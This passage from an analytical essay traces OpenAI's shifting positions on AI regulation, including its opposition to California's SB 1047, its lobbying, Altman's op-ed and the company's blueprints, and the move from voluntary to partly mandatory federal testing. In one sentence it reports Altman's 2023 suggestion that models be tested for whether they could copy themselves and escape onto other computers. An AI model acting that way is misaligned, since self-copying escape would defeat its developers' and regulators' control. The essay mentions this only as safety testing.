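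A week earlier, a committee of the state legislature had softened the bill by removing the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, a change that Anthropic had suggested, as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Kwon's letter supports this claim, since Kwon objected to state enforcement and the bill's likely economic effects but did not propose a change to any of the safety duties. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

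Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), answered in more detail the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said they had resigned because they lost trust in the company to develop AI safely, and they called the fears of an exodus "contrived". The bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving the head office would not avoid it. They wrote that OpenAI had given similar warnings about the European Union's AI Act and that developers had not left. A company could still have withheld its models from California, but it would have given up a large market.

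Saunders and Kokotajlo also compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also declared support for SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but not for OpenAI's main reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public might feel a "false sense of security". But he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only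 approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### Were OpenAI's two positions consistent?

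OpenAI consistently wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI. It supported a bill to strengthen the federal institute and opposed a state bill on the same risks. This preference is defensible, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and a state would struggle to match federal agencies' classified knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's positions are much harder to reconcile on whether rules should bind developers. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", and cited the three that OpenAI had endorsed as examples. But S. 4178 created no duty for developers and ruled out new enforcement authority, while the other two concerned research resources and education. If OpenAI had objected only to state control, Kwon could have named a federal bill with duties like those in SB 1047 or asked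 Congress to write one, but he did neither in the letter.

Saunders and Kokotajlo made this criticism at the time, writing that the federal proposals "are not a substitute for SB 1047, and OpenAI knows as much". They had left the company on bad terms, and their claim about what OpenAI knew is opinion. But the text of S. 4178 supports their criticism, since nothing in it could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

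OpenAI could also have supported both bills. SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so California's duties could have applied until Congress passed its own. The bill would have required developers to consider guidance from US AISI, which OpenAI wanted to strengthen. Kwon's concern about scarce experts was reasonable, but the bill left most testing to developers and private auditors, which would have limited how many specialists California needed.

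A better argument for treating the bills differently, which Kwon did not make, was that the science of testing was still too immature for a company's liability to depend on judgments of "unreasonable risk". Newsom came close to making it when he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

### Lobbying, and OpenAI's position by 2026

OpenAI was expanding its federal lobbying during these debates. In required disclosures, it reported spending $260,000 in 2023, its first year, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). *AI's lobbying surge and public safety*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, put the 2023 figure at $380,000, apparently because it included payments to outside firms. These totals do not show how much OpenAI spent on any one bill, and they leave out lobbying in California.

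OpenAI's lobbying spending has kept growing. The company spent $1 million in the first three months of 2026, while Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In July, PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled to a record $2.22 million, a figure that probably covers the first half of the year.

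OpenAI later changed its position on state safety laws. It asked for federal preemption in its January 2025 blueprint, and later that year its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* repeated that consistent federal rules were best for innovation. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws on frontier safety, and in July 2026 OpenAI praised all three. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard.

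Lehane wanted such laws to require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He also called for whistleblower protections and strong security standards, and wrote that critical decisions should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". SB 1047 had contained versions of all these measures, so OpenAI had come to support legal duties much like some of those in the bill it opposed in 2024. His list did not include the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

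OpenAI may have changed its position partly because three large states had passed laws. It could no longer hope to have no state rules until Congress acted, and matching laws were easier to comply with than differing ones. Lehane warned states against adding further requirements, which he called "policy creep", and described the Obernolte–Trahan draft, with its three-year preemption, as a "productive step forward". Like Kwon in 2024, he still held that states should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews of models to federal experts.

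## What did Altman's op-ed and OpenAI's economic blueprint ask of the US government?

On 25 July 2024, five days before OpenAI endorsed the three Senate bills, Altman published a *Washington Post* op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, on what he thought the United States should do about AI. He described a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries. OpenAI based two longer documents on the same idea, an infrastructure blueprint in November and an economic blueprint in January 2025. In the economic blueprint, it proposed that companies that volunteer to work with federal testers be exempt from some state laws.

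### The argument of the op-ed

Altman argued from three premises to a conclusion:

1. AI will be as momentous as electricity or the internet.
2. Either the United States and its allies will lead its development and spread the benefits, or authoritarian states will lead and use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option."
3. The United States is ahead, but authoritarian governments are spending heavily to overtake it.
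4. The United States must therefore lead a coalition of like-minded countries, with a new strategy for staying ahead.

To support the second premise, Altman predicted that authoritarian governments that led in AI would force companies to hand over user data and would develop new ways of spying and new cyberweapons. For the third, he cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Axios interviewed him the day before the op-ed appeared and reported in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* that he thought governments were not treating the matter seriously enough.

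Altman made four requests. The first was for better security against theft. Hackers might steal training data or a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy. Companies would develop the defenses with the government. The second was for far more data centers and power plants, and for investment in training engineers and researchers.

Third, Altman asked for a clear policy on "commercial diplomacy". He wanted the government to explain how it meant to apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code American companies could place in data centers abroad. He also wanted developers in friendly countries to have easy access to open-source models.

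Altman's fourth request was for international norms that emphasized safety and gave poorer countries a role. He suggested several possible models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. Another possibility was to link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building, and to create a fund that would help countries obtain computing power if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". He did not say whether the linked institutes would test AI models or what would happen if a model failed. He also did not mention the American institute, although OpenAI was negotiating with it.

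### Was there a third option?

The choice between two futures leaves out several others. Neither side might gain a lasting lead, or the United States and China might agree to limit the most dangerous uses while competing over the rest. A democratic government could also use AI to gain power over its own citizens. Altman wrote that setting norms would require the United States to "engage with China", which makes sense only if rivals can share some rules.

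His view is more persuasive as a claim that countries with the best models and the most computing power will have the greatest say over how others use AI. A country that fell behind would have less to bargain with. Altman had made a related point to the Senate in May 2023, when he said that American power over AI companies and the supply of chips could help the country set international standards.

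The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in early 2025 also gave some support to the premise that the American lead was fragile. In OpenAI's March submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models, and concluded that the lead is "not wide and is narrowing". He added that Chinese law could oblige DeepSeek to hand over user data, and that the Chinese government might compel it to manipulate its models.

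But this does not show that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. DeepSeek had narrowed the gap when no federal law required American developers to have their models tested. Someone could accept all three of Altman's premises and still think the government should require testing, for instance because a serious accident might set American AI back.

The op-ed did not ask for any such requirement. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, director Jason Green-Lowe agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety component "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but never deliver. Green-Lowe said Altman was asking for investments that would help his business, then making vague suggestions about a future international body. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also described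 an undertone in the op-ed that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

OpenAI could point out that it signed its testing agreement with US AISI a month later, which answers the charge that it had no interest in safety testing. But Green-Lowe was complaining about the lack of immediate regulation, and the agreement was voluntary.

### From the op-ed to the blueprints

OpenAI (2024) expanded the request for infrastructure in its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, published on 13 November, eight days after the presidential election. OpenAI repeated Altman's claim that there was no third option, writing that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and would go to those backed by either the United States or China.

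The company made five proposals:

- "AI economic zones", where state and federal governments would speed up permits for power plants and other AI infrastructure.
- A National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines.
- Government commitments to buy energy, which would make private investors more willing to pay for expensive projects.
- A compact among countries of the Western Hemisphere to ease access to capital, supplies and skilled workers, which might later include allies elsewhere.
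- Use of the US Navy's experience with about 100 small reactors to help build civilian ones.

None of these concerned model testing. OpenAI returned to testing in its economic blueprint, *AI in America*, published on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump's inauguration. It combined the infrastructure plans with proposals on security, exports, children's safety and labeling AI-generated images and sound.

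In the foreword, Chris Lehane compared AI to the car. He wrote that Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of each car with a flag, had stunted the industry, while American officials had helped carmakers by building roads. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI* objected to the implication that basic safety rules for AI would resemble that law. The comparison also omits that Congress made federal safety standards for cars mandatory in 1966.

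### Infrastructure, exports and training data

In the economic blueprint, OpenAI again proposed economic zones and repeated its figure of $175 billion waiting to be invested. Its main discussion of the money linked only to an earlier OpenAI paper. Two months later, OpenAI wrote of "hundreds of billions". Even if investors had such sums waiting, they could choose projects in countries aligned with neither power or invest in something other than AI, so the figure is weak evidence that they must choose between American and Chinese projects.

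OpenAI also asked the government to share the risk of building new projects. Under its proposed "federal backstops", the government would promise to buy some of their output and help them borrow. This could get power plants built that private lenders would not finance alone, but taxpayers could lose money if demand was lower than expected.

In one proposal, OpenAI wanted governments to require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute" (computing power) for research connected to local industries. Kansas, for example, might set up a center for AI in farming. OpenAI was thus willing to accept a legal requirement on education and research, though it asked for a voluntary arrangement on testing.

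OpenAI wanted the government to let companies share frontier models securely with allies and partner countries while limiting exports to adversaries. The company argued that allies would then build on American technology. In the March submission, Lehane expanded this into a proposal that divided countries into three groups. Countries that committed to democratic principles for AI would face the lightest controls. Those that had failed to stop restricted chips from reaching China would have to meet stricter security conditions, and China and its close partners would remain shut out.

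OpenAI also wanted developers to keep the ability to train models on all publicly available information. It wanted to protect creators from unauthorized digital replicas, but did not propose letting them refuse to have their work used in training. Altman had sounded more accommodating in 2023, when he told senators that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used". By March 2025 Lehane was warning that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies could not rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

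### Voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws

The proposal with the greatest bearing on outside checks takes up one paragraph of the economic blueprint. It would have worked in four steps:

1. The federal government would create a defined route by which developers of large language models could choose to work with it.
2. A company that joined would help federal experts decide which evaluations to run, and they would test its models for risks to national security.
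3. The experts, some with access to classified intelligence, would share information to help the company improve its safeguards.
4. In return, the company would receive preemption from state regulations on the types of risk that the same federal agencies handled.

Preemption ordinarily applies to everyone a state law covers, but here it would have applied only to companies that joined the federal program. If a state required developers to have an auditor check their precautions against biological weapons, for example, participants could avoid that requirement, while other developers would still have to comply. This would have given developers a strong reason to join, which the 2024 agreement with US AISI lacked.

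OpenAI did not specify how much access a company would have to give, or whether a company that withdrew would lose the benefit. It also proposed no consequence for ignoring a bad result. The company in the example could therefore exchange an enforceable state duty for federal advice that it was free to reject.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, called this a "fully optional safe harbor" and a request for "less than zero" federal regulation of safety. With no federal rules at all, states could still impose their own, but under OpenAI's plan participating companies would escape state rules without taking on federal ones. Mowshowitz still agreed with most of the blueprint's requests, including those for sharing security information and helping companies test models on secure government computers.

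David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly wrote that OpenAI conceded very little and asked for "total preemption" of state safety rules. "Total" is too strong, because OpenAI limited the exemption to risks that national security agencies would handle. But those were largely the risks SB 1047 had addressed, so the exemption would have covered much of what states might want to regulate in frontier models. Robusto also praised the economic zones, the measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the plans for closer work between developers and security agencies.

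OpenAI argued for a single national rule by citing federal expertise and the patchwork of state laws, as Kwon had when opposing SB 1047. In March 2025, Lehane added that states had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. By July 2026, he was also arguing that a patchwork would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies.

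The figure of 781 overstates the burden because it counts proposals on every aspect of AI, and legislatures reject many of the bills they consider. The concern about inconsistent rules is still reasonable, and critics of the industry have shared it. At the 2023 Senate hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted a new regulatory agency, warned that different rules in Missouri and California could force companies to train additional models at great expense.

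These reasons, like those in Kwon's letter, support federal rules but don't show that those rules should be voluntary, since a mandatory federal test would remove the patchwork of state laws equally well.

### What OpenAI asked for before and after

Altman had once proposed a mandatory system himself. The table compares his 2023 proposals with OpenAI's later ones.

| Proposal | Federal testing before release | Government power to stop a release | State laws |
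|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | Required above a capability threshold | Yes, through licensing | Not among his proposals |
| Economic blueprint, January 2025 | Voluntary | None proposed | Exemption for participating companies |
| White House submission, March 2025 | Voluntary | None proposed | Exemption, with other protection from liability |
| Federal framework, June 2026 | Required for the most capable models | Explicitly none | Preemption of frontier safety laws |

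On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would form an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain level of capability. He would also require models to pass tests before deployment, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. He would require audits by independent experts as well.

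However, Altman told another senator that licensing was for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it. His prepared statement was also more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements. Registration might only oblige a developer to tell the government about a model. Even so, he had publicly accepted that an agency should be able to put a developer out of business for failing to meet safety standards.

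By March 2025, OpenAI wanted cooperation "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Lehane suggested that a "reimagined" US AISI might act as a single "front door" to the government. Companies that used it would get an easier path to federal contracts and protection from liability, including from state laws like SB 1047. He acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws would need an act of Congress.

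Altman returned to the Senate that May. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. When senators asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, he had favored requiring models to pass tests.

OpenAI then partly returned to its earlier position. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which it published on 2 June 2026, asked Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI would examine the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wanted yearly independent audits and enforceable penalties, and it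 opposed blanket protection from liability.

This would be a stronger check than the voluntary route of 2025, because a company could neither decline the test nor keep an embarrassing result to itself, but it would be much weaker than a license. Two of OpenAI's conditions could limit it further. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and if CAISI then missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore leave the requirement with little effect by underfunding CAISI.

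Another difficulty is that the blueprint's most important requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that took the blueprint's title. OpenAI had partly allowed for this by proposing to phase in CAISI's duties, but that would also delay the mandatory tests.

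Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called this plan a serious starting point and thought much better of it than of the 2025 one, but he worried that Congress might preempt state laws and then enforce the federal ones weakly or selectively. He also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who favored testing by a civilian agency because it was less likely to turn into a licensing system.

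Mowshowitz also expected that the government would find a way to stop a release if test results were alarming enough, whatever the law said. This became more plausible a month later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after receiving what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). But without a statutory process, officials can apply such pressure unevenly and need not publish their reasons.

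OpenAI attributed its renewed support for binding rules to advances in AI, particularly early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that this prospect demanded "more than voluntary commitments". He endorsed four more California bills, some of which he said OpenAI had not supported in the past. He wanted states to keep raising their standards until Congress acted, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had sought relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation.

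The company has kept Altman's idea of an American-led coalition. In July 2026 he proposed an international forum that would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that followed its rules access to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This built on the 2024 suggestion of a fund for countries that accepted democratic protocols. In September, Lehane went further and called for shared international standards on when AI development should slow or stop. For domestic law, he still referred Congress to the June blueprint, under which CAISI could not block a release.
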